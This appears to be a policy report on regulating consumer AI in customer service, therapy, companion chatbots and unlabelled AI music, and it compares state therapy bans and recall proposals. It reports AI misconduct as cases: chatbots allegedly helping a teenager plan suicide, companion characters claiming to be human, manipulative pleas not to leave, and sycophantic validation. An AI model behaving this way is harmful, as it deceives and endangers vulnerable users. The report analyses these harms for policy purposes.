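# Regulating consumer uses of AI that may degrade service or harm users: customer service, therapy, companions and unlabelled entertainment

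## The consumer uses in dispute and why people want them regulated

Companies have begun to use AI in place of humans to answer complaints, listen to people in distress, keep lonely people company and produce songs that appear beside human recordings on streaming services. Most of this is legal, but critics want new rules, ranging from on-screen notices to outright bans. Their opponents think that existing law covers the real abuses and that adults can decide for themselves what to talk to or listen to. Much of the dispute is taking place in American state legislatures. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for legislators, counts more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to biased decision software. Almost 150 of them became law.

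### The four uses

A customer service chatbot is an AI system that responds to a company's customers in human-like language, by text or voice. The people who complain about these chatbots mostly wanted to reach a human agent. The blogger Yves, introducing Naked Capitalism's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health* (2025), describes retailers and service firms that use chatbots to keep customers away from human agents, "mainly by being enormously annoying time sinks", much as phone menus do. This is one angry customer's guess at the firms' motive. A company would probably say that its chatbot answers routine questions faster, and for some questions it surely does.

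AI therapy means any chatbot that offers treatment for mental distress or that people use for it, even if the company doesn't sell it for that purpose. People often confide in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude, which companies sell for any task. Adam Raine was 16 when he began using ChatGPT in September 2024. Within weeks it had become his main confidant, and his parents' lawsuit alleges that within months it was helping him plan his death. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* that the court filings allege ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, far more often than Adam did. These are the plaintiffs' allegations, and they concern a product that nobody designed as a therapist.

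A companion chatbot is a system built to keep up a social or emotional relationship with its user over many conversations. Companies market these products as a cure for loneliness, as emotional support or as harmless fun, according to Public Citizen, an American consumer group. Families have sued over what happened to teenagers who used chatbots. In the lawsuits that Curl and Rozenshtein summarise, plaintiffs allege that chatbots discouraged users from seeking help from parents or professionals, and that some had sexual exchanges with minors. Some companion characters also claim to be human. In a small test in November 2026, described in *The Ticker Tape*, the Leicester law professor Andelka Phillips asked a character on the companion service Character.AI "are you human?", and it answered yes with a soft laugh. A second character, playing Oscar Wilde, also claimed to be "quite human". An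 adult who chose that character from a menu presumably knows the claim is false, but it is less clear that a lonely 14-year-old would still keep that in mind after six months.

The last use is entertainment, whether songs, images, films or text, that is made by AI but not labelled as such. Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, scans the music it receives and tags albums that its detector identifies as fully AI-generated. A listener who transfers playlists from a rival service may learn from a tag that a favourite band does not exist.

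### How common they are

One in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support, while 42% use them to search for information, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The share who use them for emotional support rises to one in five among adults under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), which draws on the same February survey. The health research group KFF (2026) found that 16% of all adults had sought information about their mental health from AI in the past year, but that question is broader and would count someone who looked up the side effects of an antidepressant.

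Estimates of how many young people use chatbots for mental health support vary widely. KPRC's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) reports a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million people, had used chatbots for mental health advice. Use appears to be growing. AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots* reports that RAND, a research institute, put the share at around 13% in early 2025 and 19% that November. Yet *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England found only 2.7% using them for this purpose. Differences in the questions probably explain much of this sevenfold gap. RAND asked about advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which would include a teenager who asks ChatGPT how to handle a row with a friend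 but might not think of that as mental health support. The American sample also ran up to age 21.

Companionship is harder to count, because these surveys do not separate companion apps from ChatGPT. The nearest figure is that 16% of American teenagers use AI for casual conversation, from another Pew study summarised in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026). The polls do not measure customer service at all, because their questions cover what people choose to use chatbots for, not chatbots that a company such as a bank routes its customers to.

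Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, but they attract only 1–3% of streams (Wendel 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one such track in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users in an eight-country Ipsos poll thought they had none (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). This comparison is imperfect because the figures describe different groups, a single track is enough to put someone in the 57%, and Deezer sells its detection technology to the rest of the industry. Even so, many listeners must be wrong about whether their playlists include AI-generated music.

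### What "corrosive" means

Critics sometimes call such uses corrosive. In this report, a corrosive use is a lawful consumer use of AI that critics say causes harm that is small or hard to see each time but adds up. The term expresses a critic's judgement and is not a legal category.

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey make a similar argument in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025). According to the summary in Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they hold that AI in most instances works exactly as intended and does its damage in doing so. They are writing about courts, universities and the press, but consumer uses of AI can also do harm without malfunctioning and without anyone intending it. Such damage might go unopposed for a reason Hartzog gave earlier in *Two AI Truths and a Lie* (2024), which is mostly about data collection. He predicts that people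 will protest at first and then settle into "a begrudging and fatalistic acceptance".

This leaves out fraud, deliberate misuse and catastrophic risk, which often get mixed in. Deezer estimates that up to 85% of the streams on fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that somebody faked plays, usually to collect royalties. The complaint considered here concerns the remaining streams, where a real person listens without being told that the music is AI-generated. Deliberate misuse, such as making a deepfake of a classmate or automating a phishing campaign, is excluded because the user sets out to hurt someone. Catastrophic risk is the worry that AI will help build weapons or escape human control. Curl and Rozenshtein also separate psychological harms from security threats in their list of six kinds of AI harm. The four uses don't fit that list neatly. Companions and therapy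 bots fall under psychological harm and AI songs partly under economic harm, but an hour lost to a useless chatbot has no clear category.

Some people group most of these uses together. The most prominent text to do so is the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which warns of a race to replace humans as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions" but does not cover customer service. Its backers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Ralph Nader and Steve Bannon, according to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). In December 2025, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed a similar grouping in an AI bill of rights, which combined a ban on "licensed" therapy by AI, parental controls on chatbots, notice to consumers who are dealing with a machine, and protection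 of people's likenesses (WUSF, 2025). The academic paper *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) treats lost agency, companionship, care and labour as products of one design choice, the conversational interface.

The groupings disagree about how concerns over these consumer uses relate to larger fears about AI. The declaration covers both attachment-forming chatbots and a halt to the superintelligence race. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* takes nearly the opposite approach, arguing that talk of existential risk is often disconnected from people's material lives and that campaigners should start from harms people already feel.

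A fair objection to the word "corrosion" is that it assumes what its users ought to prove. Many products do a little harm to some people, and calling the sum "corrosion" does not show that it is large or that it exceeds the benefit. The Raine case fits the definition only partly. The alleged harm built up over thousands of messages, few of which would have alarmed anyone alone, but a death is neither small nor hard to see. The cases that move legislators are the ones where the harm stopped being gradual.

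### Why a market might not correct the harm

Ordinarily a bad product loses its customers. Critics have four reasons to doubt that this will happen here, and the reasons apply unevenly.

Consumers may be unable to judge a product's quality even after using it. Someone in distress wants to feel understood, and a chatbot that agrees with everything will make them feel that way. Psychiatric Times (2025) warns that chatbots' strong tendency to validate users can feed self-destructive thoughts. If that is right, satisfaction is a poor measure of safety. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* cites KFF polling in which 85% of people who used AI for mental health information were at least somewhat satisfied, but that figure would be much the same whether the advice was good or merely agreeable. The problem is simpler with music, since listeners who don't know that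 a track is synthetic cannot choose to avoid it.

Leaving can also be hard. When a bank adopts a chatbot after a customer has opened his account, the bank keeps the savings while he waits for help. Changing banks is more trouble than one bad chat, so he stays, and the bank doesn't learn that the chatbot served him badly. A companion's user isn't bound by a contract and can delete the app in seconds, but Curl and Rozenshtein describe companions as products engineered to maximise engagement through personalised content and simulated empathy.

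Some harms also fall on third parties, including parents, friends, emergency rooms and musicians. A study for CISAC, the international body of authors' societies, estimated that AI puts nearly 25% of creators' revenues at risk by 2028, as much as €4 billion. Losing income to a cheaper rival that listeners prefer is painful but ordinary competition, which economists would not count as a market failure. It becomes one if listeners would have chosen differently had they known the music was AI-generated, or if fake streams take money from the royalty pool that musicians share.

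Finally, the harm may show up late, after millions of people have formed the habit. When *Psychiatric Times* searched for reports of chatbot harms in 2025, it knew of no systematic monitoring of them. Curl and Rozenshtein add that the companies suspected of causing harm often hold the only data on how people behave, that heavy use is easy to confuse with addiction, and that many things besides a chatbot affect a person's mood. They also observe that fast-moving harms make the strongest case for prevention. Slow harms ought to leave time to react, but only if someone is monitoring them.

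### The case that people know what they want

Many users know they are talking to a machine and are glad of it. Most of the young Americans in the *JAMA Pediatrics* study said the advice helped. One in five people who use AI for health information told KFF that cost or access was a major reason, and the share was higher among the young and the poor. Without AI, they may get no help. A survey researcher interviewed by Powell (2026), in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, thinks chatbots could help make up for a shortage of clinicians if their advice is sound. Most of the dispute is about whether it is. A therapist in TechRadar's *No wonder people are turning to it* argues that banning AI companions could deepen the loneliness that drives people to them. In the Ipsos poll, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once, out of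 curiosity.

The English survey also supports this side. Nearly all the students who used chatbots for support did so in addition to getting help from friends, family or professionals. The American study found that nearly two-thirds of users had told no one about their chatbot use. Both findings can be true, since a teenager may talk to her mother about her anxiety without mentioning the chatbot. But secrecy makes it less likely that anyone would notice bad advice.

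The wider public is doubtful. In June 2026, 39% of Americans said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 19% said they do more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*. Younger adults, who use chatbots most, are also largely pessimistic, and sizable shares of Americans are unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* (2026). These opinions are weak evidence about health, but they explain why politicians are interested. The sociologist Sherry Turkle disputes the premise of the access argument. In American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, she asks whether AI is an appropriate therapist at all, and what therapy becomes once people think a chatbot could do it.

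The argument from choice is at its weakest in customer service, where the user has usually chosen nothing.

### The legal tools

Lawmakers have six main tools, and most camps want more than one.

- A ban forbids the use. Illinois and Nevada have banned AI therapy, according to IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich, which warns that bans can have unintended effects across a whole population. The tool attracts people who share Turkle's doubt that a machine belongs in the role.
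- Approval before sale makes a company show that its product is safe first. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* wants chatbots tested "like drugs" for whether they increase suicidal thinking or worsen mental disorders.
- A design duty obliges a company to build a product in a certain way, for instance without features that foster emotional dependence, meaning reliance that a user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other relationships or activities. Critics of companion chatbots tend to favour it. So does Hartzog, and Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists* likewise places responsibility on design and deployment instead of on users' self-restraint.
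- A right to a human obliges a company to connect a customer to a person on request. It is the remedy that critics of automated customer service ask for.
- Disclosure tells a person that they are dealing with a machine, and a label does the same for a finished work. Few proposals are as popular: 80% of the Ipsos respondents want labels on AI music. Hartzog thinks transparency and consent will not be enough.
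- Liability lets injured people claim compensation afterwards. Those who would rely on existing law prefer it, because it needs no forecast of which products will do harm. The declaration wants it as well, with time limits that allow for harm that emerges slowly.

*Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, sets out the existing-law camp's general position that a few worries about AI call for rules aimed at AI, but most do not. Prevention is worth more when a harm cannot be undone, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, but it requires lawmakers to predict the harm and risks restricting uses that do good. Because a company can compensate a customer for a wasted afternoon but not for a suicide, demands for bans and prior approval focus on therapy and companions, and hardly anyone proposes licensing AI-generated songs.

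## The case for banning AI therapy or approving it first

American states license therapists because patients cannot easily tell good treatment from bad and a serious mistake can be fatal. A therapist has to train, practise under supervision and pass an exam before seeing clients alone, and a state board can revoke the licence. Supporters of a ban on AI therapy think that a chatbot doing the same work should have to meet the same conditions, and that it cannot meet them.

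### The licensing argument

State senator Steve Padilla made this case in California for SB 903, a bill the legislature passed in August 2026. In his office's press release *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, he argued that AI can be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself". His fact sheet, quoted in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), adds that AI "does not carry the legal or ethical responsibilities of a licensed professional". Professional bodies co-sponsored the bill. Scott Parker of the California Psychological Association said a chatbot cannot provide "clinical judgment, accountability, and human connection". Joy Alafia, who runs the state's association of marriage and family therapists, warned that the technology can miss emotional cues, worsen a psychotic episode or offer validation in place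 of guidance.

Accountability is the strongest item on Parker's list, because better software will not provide it. A patient harmed by a therapist can complain to a board that can end the therapist's career, but a chatbot has no licence to lose. A supervisor reviews a trainee therapist's cases, whereas no named clinician answers for what a consumer chatbot tells its users. Therapists also owe duties to people other than their patients. Since the *Tarasoff* decision of 1976, a Californian psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens to kill someone has had to take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. A chatbot that receives the same threat is not a psychotherapist, so this duty does not apply to it.

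Some of the press release's other points are weaker. It lists chatbots' inability to pick up tone and eye contact, which is true of a text chatbot but less obviously true of one that listens and watches through a phone. SB 903 would also have stopped AI from detecting emotions unless a clinician reviewed the result, so the bill restricted a skill its author complained chatbots lack. The release cites a survey in which 80% of American Psychiatric Association members worried that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. That is a reason to train therapists but has no bearing on whether a chatbot is safe.

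The professions also have an interest in the outcome. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025), one declared purpose of the Illinois ban is to protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. In Nevada the social workers' association, NASW-NV, led the campaign, and its *AI regulation in Nevada* describes a threat to public safety and to "the integrity of licensed professionals". The professions can be right about the danger even if it also threatens their income, but their interest is a reason to check whether each clause protects patients or only therapists.

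Even if every premise is true, the argument establishes only that someone should be accountable for therapy, not that it has to be a licensed human. A company can also pay damages, report injuries to a regulator and lose its permission to sell.

### Calling a product a therapist

The statutes forbid three acts: claiming that a product is a therapist, delivering therapy by AI, and letting clinicians delegate their judgement to AI. Banning the first is the least controversial. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character named "Psychologist" that claims expertise in empathy and active listening and answers anxious messages with reassurance.

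A California law, AB 489, has targeted such claims since January 2026. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, companies that develop or deploy an AI system may not use any term, letter or phrase, in advertising or in the product, that implies a licensed human is providing the care. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and the relevant licensing board can seek an injunction. The law places almost no burden on an honest company, but it also does little about the treatment, because a company can rename its character "Good Listener" and leave its replies unchanged.

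Nevada went further. Under Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), anyone who operates or provides an AI system is forbidden to state or imply any of the following:

- that the system is capable of providing professional mental or behavioural health care;
- that a user can obtain such care by conversing with it;
- that the system, or any avatar or feature of it, is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist, doctor or the like.

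The first item covers true statements as well as false ones. A company whose chatbot had matched human therapists in a good trial still couldn't tell Nevadans that the chatbot could treat depression. AB 489 avoids this problem because the claim it bans, that a licensed human is giving the care, is never true of a chatbot.

### Delivering therapy by AI

The next clause of Nevada's law bars a provider from making available an AI system "specifically programmed" to give a service that would count as professional mental health care if a person gave it. The law took effect on July 1, 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025).

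Illinois followed in August with a law that regulates the service instead of the software. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, explicitly including therapy through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as any service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. That would cover a breathing-exercise app if the Act did not exempt publicly available self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. Nevada has a similar exemption.

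Illinois also exempts religious counselling, which it defines as the work of clergy and other religious leaders, and peer support, which it defines as help from people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction. A chatbot is not a religious leader and has no such experience, so a software company would find these exemptions hard to use. Neither state exempts a product that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared as a treatment. It is harder to say whether the two laws cover general-purpose chatbots.

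Illinois can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, with a state department setting the amount after a hearing and considering the degree of harm. Nevada's maximum is $15,000 per violation, which the state's health division must sue to collect. Neither statute gives private parties a right to sue or defines a single violation. A banned app with 10,000 users in Illinois could be fined up to $100 million if each user counts as a violation, but only $10,000 if the app counts as one, which is less than many companies spend on adverts each month.

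Nevada's drafters apparently did not expect the ban to end AI therapy. The section that contains the ban also, sensibly, requires the health division to publish educational materials for the public, including best practices for people who use or might use AI to seek relief from a mental health condition.

Utah regulated mental health chatbots in the same year and left them on the market. Under its HB 452, a company has to tell users that they are dealing with AI before they first use the chatbot, again when they return after a week away, and whenever they ask. The law also restricts companies from selling what users type or using it to target adverts. A company gains a legal defence if it files a written policy with the state, covering matters such as testing, safety and the involvement of licensed therapists, and follows it. Supporters of a ban would say that this does not answer the licensing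 argument, and they are right about disclosure, because a man in crisis who learns that he is talking to a machine still doesn't know whether its advice is any good. The filed policy comes closer to an answer, because the company has to write down who checked the product.

The number of states that now ban AI therapy depends on what counts as a ban. Illinois and Nevada certainly forbid the service itself, so the minimum is two. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) adds Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but this trade-press count may mix different kinds of law. California's licensing board lists four states that have begun to develop laws on AI in therapy, including Pennsylvania and Florida, which are not among Ruder's seven.

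### Handing over a clinician's judgement

Both statutes also restrict therapists, more strictly than their reputation as chatbot bans suggests. In Illinois, a licensed professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may generate recommendations or treatment plans only if the professional reviews and approves them.

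Suppose that a counselling practice in Chicago wants to use AI for three jobs.

It first wants software to write up the notes. Illinois allows this as "supplementary support", but the counsellor stays fully responsible for the output, including errors such as "client denies suicidal thoughts" when the client never mentioned the subject. If the software records or transcribes the session, she must tell the client in writing that she is using AI and for what purpose, and get his written agreement. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as agreement, and he can withdraw his agreement later.

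The practice also wants a draft treatment plan for each client. This too is lawful, as long as the counsellor reviews and approves the draft. The Act sets no standard for the review, so a tired counsellor with thirty drafts to clear could approve each in ten seconds and still arguably comply.

The third job is for a chatbot to hold short sessions with clients between appointments. Illinois forbids this even if the counsellor designs the exercises, reads every transcript the next morning and phones anyone who worries her, because the rule on therapeutic communication, unlike the one on treatment plans, has no exception for supervised use. Therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress in a clinical or professional setting, so the rule can also cause trouble for simpler software. If a client answers an automated appointment reminder with "I can't face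 it today" and the system replies that it is sorry and that this sounds hard, the practice has a legal problem.

The client can still talk to ChatGPT at home all night. That conversation may be worse for him than the practice's version, and no clinician will read it.

The Illinois definition of a licensed professional ends with a catch-all for other authorised therapists "except for a physician", which seems to exempt psychiatrists from the limits on counsellors. Read literally, it might also bar psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy at all, which the legislature almost certainly did not intend.

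The practice would have less freedom with paperwork in Nevada. A therapist there may use AI only for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and managing session notes, and must independently check the accuracy of any records and notes it compiles or generates. A breach is unprofessional conduct, so her own board disciplines her. The final text of SB 903, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have been more permissive than either law.

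| The practice's use of AI | Illinois | Nevada | California's SB 903 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from a recorded session | Lawful with written consent | Lawful if the therapist checks them | Lawful with documented consent, spoken or written |
| Draft treatment plan | Lawful if the therapist approves it | Probably unlawful, since planning treatment is not administration | Lawful if the therapist approves it |
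| Chatbot sessions between visits | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful with a therapist's review and approval, or without them if the FDA has cleared the product for that use and it meets federal privacy law |
| Detecting a client's mood from his voice | Unlawful | Probably unlawful | Lawful with a therapist's review and approval |

Nevada has separate rules for schools. A public school may not use AI to do the mental health work of its counsellors, psychologists or social workers. But the state's education department must write a policy on how those staff may use AI while they counsel pupils. The policy must include a way to examine whether the AI is accurate and effective, which no other part of the Nevada law requires.

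### How California's bill failed

California came close to requiring approval before sale for AI therapy through SB 903, which Padilla's office presented as a ban on AI therapy bots. The final text forbade companies to advertise or purport to offer psychotherapy through companion chatbots. But it would have let AI talk to patients without a clinician reviewing the exchange if the product complied with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and the FDA had approved or cleared it for that use.

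The bill also protected therapists whose employers make them use a bad tool, which Illinois's law does not. A therapist would not have faced discipline for a violation caused solely by features outside her control, and her employer would have had to make sure the tool complied.

LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records votes in favour of the bill of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate. The press release gives the Assembly vote as 71 to 4, which does not match the official record. California Hospital Association's *2026 Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Outcomes* (2026) lists the association as opposed to the bill unless it was amended, a position it took before the summer's amendments.

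Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903 on September 30, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected in his veto message to the breadth of the restrictions, including a requirement that clinicians directly approve routine screening determinations, and invited further work on a narrower approach.

The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire with nine questions and a top score of 27, shows how the screening rule would have worked. SB 903 would have let software ask the questions, add up a score of 17 and send it to a clinician. Without the clinician's approval, the software could not have told the patient that 17 suggests moderately severe depression, or moved him up the waiting list. Approving results would be a minor chore for a single practice, but a hospital system that screens thousands of people a month would need staff to sign off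 each one, and patients might wait longer for help. Newsom's objection is fair in the easy cases, but the bill was written with harder ones in mind, where a mistake about who can wait could be fatal.

Both votes were well above the two-thirds that an override requires, but overrides are rare, and the two-year session ended at the end of November. Padilla would have to introduce a new bill. California still has its ban on posing as a clinician and AB 1979, which Newsom signed. That law bars AI from independently performing functions that the state reserves for licensed clinicians, and it brings health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality rules, as Nonalgorithmic reports. Psychotherapy is a reserved function, so a prosecutor might try to use AB 1979 against a therapy app. But the law's central duty falls on health facilities, and an app company isn't obviously one.

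Even if SB 903 had been signed, it would have depended on boards with little experience of software companies. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences had received only "a few" complaints about AI in therapy over the previous year, and all the examples it gives concern human therapists. One used AI for notes after the client had declined, another accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool, and a third used AI to guide a session. These complaints are reasons to regulate clinicians, but they are poor evidence of whether chatbots harm users, since someone hurt by a chatbot is unlikely to think of complaining to a board that licenses therapists.

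The board expected about 150 more complaints a year under SB 903 and asked for one half-time analyst to handle them. It also said that if a chatbot gave therapy without claiming a particular profession, it would be unclear which of four boards should act. The legislature responded by letting the director of the state's consumer affairs department decide. That settles which board takes a complaint, but a half-time analyst would still have to handle cases against technology companies and their lawyers.

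### Approval before sale

A second group within this camp accepts the premises of the licensing argument but would allow therapy software on to the market if it passes a regulator's review. It would treat the software like a pill, which has no licence to lose either, and which patients take because a regulator has looked at the trials.

The FDA can already require some AI therapy apps to get its permission before they are sold. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. A device can get "clearance" if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through the De Novo process, in which its maker must show reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. The riskiest devices need full approval. The FDA usually doesn't require permission for low-risk products that only promote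 general wellness, such as an app that promises to help people relax, but it does for an app that promises to treat major depression.

In 2024 the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app for adults with depression who are also receiving other outpatient treatment. It gives patients set exercises and lessons, so its makers could test nearly everything it would show them. A chatbot built on a large language model writes a new reply each time, which makes it much harder to test.

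The FDA took up that difficulty on November 6, 2025, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The agency had authorised none by then. It asked the panel to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and then how the risks would change if people could buy it without a prescription. The panel only gives advice, so it did not approve any device.

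Approval is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a drug in one respect, because a pill's chemical stays the same after the trial, while a software company may want to replace a chatbot's underlying model every few months. Requiring a new trial for each replacement would keep patients on old models, but requiring none would soon leave regulators with evidence about a product that no longer exists. A regulator can agree in advance which changes a company may make and how it must retest them, as the FDA does for some other AI devices. For a therapy chatbot, the regulator would have to decide which tests would reveal that a new model handles a suicidal user worse than the old one.

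Britain uses much the same test to decide which products are medical devices. Under 2025 guidance from the MHRA, its medicines and devices regulator, a digital mental health product is a medical device if it has a medical purpose, such as treating depression, and its software does enough to serve that purpose. A second body, NICE, then advises on what the National Health Service should use. In 2023 NICE provisionally recommended several digital therapies for anxiety and depression, for use with support from a clinician while the developers collected more evidence. American ban laws offer no such middle course. Provisional recommendations are easier to manage in a country where one health service is the main buyer and can demand the data, but they do not stop people from downloading wellness apps.

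### Tested products and untested ones

The main objection to the bans is that they remove the wrong products. *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, warns that the law could prematurely deny residents "a new form of safe and effective treatment". The wording of the statutes gives this objection some support. Nevada forbids products specifically programmed to give therapy, which includes a depression chatbot whose maker hired clinicians, ran a trial and was honest about its purpose. A company that offers a sympathetic character "for entertainment" has a much better defence, even if its users tell the character the same things. A company is therefore legally safest if it makes no therapeutic claims and avoids collecting evidence that its product treats anyone.

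Padilla's office made a related mistake when it listed the "AI Therapists" that companies had begun to offer. The list includes both TherapistGPT and Therabot, a Dartmouth College research system that has been tested in a randomised trial. Even if the trial is unconvincing, the two don't belong in the same category.

One reply from supporters of a ban is that the loss is mostly hypothetical. If the FDA had authorised no generative AI product for mental health by late 2025, then Illinois and Nevada took away no approved chatbot, and they can amend their laws once one is approved. This argument is reasonable for 2025 but weakens over time, because trials are expensive and investors have less reason to fund them if several states would prohibit the resulting product. Legislatures are also slow to reopen a law that a well-organised profession supports.

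The second reply is that people trust a product more when it calls itself therapy, and may therefore delay seeing a human. *SB 903* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) raises the same concern about overreliance on "AI therapists" with no clinical oversight. A user disappointed by an AI therapist may also conclude that therapy does not work for him, when the same disappointment with a general-purpose chatbot might have convinced him that he needed a professional. This argument is plausible and justifies strict rules on what companies may claim, but it does not justify banning a product whose claim to provide therapy is well supported.

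An exemption for products that the FDA has cleared for the purpose would meet most of the objection and require little compromise from the ban's supporters. SB 903 contained one, and the Californian psychologists and family therapists who sponsored the bill evidently accepted it. Illinois and Nevada could copy the clause, though they might want to tighten it. The FDA can clear a product because it is similar to an earlier device, so a state that wants proof could require evidence from trials of the product itself.

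The exemption would not help with the untested products, and requiring approval would handle them no better than a ban. The FDA's jurisdiction also depends largely on what the maker intends and claims, so the company with the "entertainment" character can avoid federal device law as easily as Nevada's. Both approaches mainly restrict companies that admit to offering treatment.

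## The case for restricting companion chatbots

Critics of companion chatbots want regulation to be based on a product's effects on its users, regardless of its maker's stated purpose. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, the law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026) calls this a shift from intent to impact. She points out that American regulators make drug companies prove that a pill is safe before selling it, but have long assumed that software carries no comparable risk.

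### Why critics blame the design

Bernstein divides the harm into missing guardrails, addictive design and disrupted social development. The missing guardrails have drawn news coverage. Bots have encouraged users to hurt themselves and carried on sexual role-play with minors. Bernstein writes that some bring up these subjects unprompted and return to them later. Companies can reduce such failures with filters and testing, and most legislation so far requires little more.

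Addictive design would remain even if the filters were perfect. Companies give companions a human voice, a memory of earlier conversations, an invented life story and a habit of flattery. Bernstein cites a Harvard Business School study in which a bot told a user who was trying to leave: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" No filter for dangerous content would stop that message, because it mentions nothing dangerous. Some proposals single out sexual features, but an article in Tech Policy Press argues that compulsive use comes from human-like design, which general-purpose assistants also have.

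Companion chatbots might hinder teenagers' social development. Teenagers learn to handle disagreement and embarrassment by experiencing them, and a companion that is always available and reassuring could deprive them of that practice. Adults might lose social skills they already have. This is the least proven part of the case for restriction. Because nobody has yet grown up with these products, Bernstein relies largely on research into child development and on an advisory in which the American Psychological Association says companions "may" displace real relationships. She also reports that Americans aged 15 to 24 spent about 150 minutes a day with friends in person in 2003 and 35 in 2024. Most of that fall came before companion chatbots were popular, so it is evidence of how lonely their young users may already be, but not of the chatbots' effects.

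Bernstein doesn't expect the market to help, because a company that makes its companion less clingy will lose users to rivals that don't. Goutbeek (2026), writing for the European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels, also focuses on design and examines the "business logic of emotional connection" behind it. The argument best fits services that sell adverts, since every extra hour of use brings in money. A subscription service earns the same from someone who chats for ten minutes a day as from someone who chats for five hours, and the second user costs more to serve. But it still has a reason to make leaving painful, because a user who leaves stops paying.

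### Bans as recalls

Bernstein would require companies to show before launch that a companion stays within its guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Since many companions are already on sale, her more urgent proposal is to let an agency, perhaps the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body, recall a harmful companion from the market until its maker fixes it. Carmakers and device makers start most recalls themselves, partly because they know the regulator could force them to. A chatbot would be easier to recall than a car because the company could disable a feature by remote update, as carmakers already do for some software faults. Companies would also have to report harmful effects and patterns of use, such as how many hours people spend with a bot. Bernstein thinks this would cost them little because they already collect such data for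 advertising and training.

She then argues that the bills people call bans are effectively recalls. They outlaw only chatbots that simulate companionship for children, and a company can come back with a safer product. Similarly, more than a third of drug applications to the FDA first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval.

The comparison to a recall is useful, but it makes the bills look better than they are. A recall normally begins with a defect in a particular product, and the manufacturer knows what to repair. A bill that keeps minors away from every chatbot that simulates friendship identifies no defect in any particular chatbot and sets no test that a companion could pass. A company could offer its chatbot to minors again only by removing the companionship, which would make it a different product. Bernstein's own standard for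 readmission is also hard to meet. If a company must show that its bot does not disrupt children's social development, someone has to give the bot to children and wait, possibly for years, to see the effects.

The recall label better suits bills that name unsafe features, because a company can remove those features and keep the rest of the chatbot. New York's S9051, which Bernstein cites, lists emotional appeals and the retention of personal information in memory among the features that a chatbot may not use with minors.

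### Relational accountability

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026), by a lawyer, a psychologist and an information systems scholar, argues for broader regulation. They support the usual measures, which they call "locks and blocks". Locks keep vulnerable people out, mostly through age limits, and blocks stop a chatbot from producing harmful content. But they think that much of the harm comes from a relationship that develops over months, in which no single message would break a rule. They therefore also want "relational" measures that address the relationship itself, and ways to hold the provider accountable for it.

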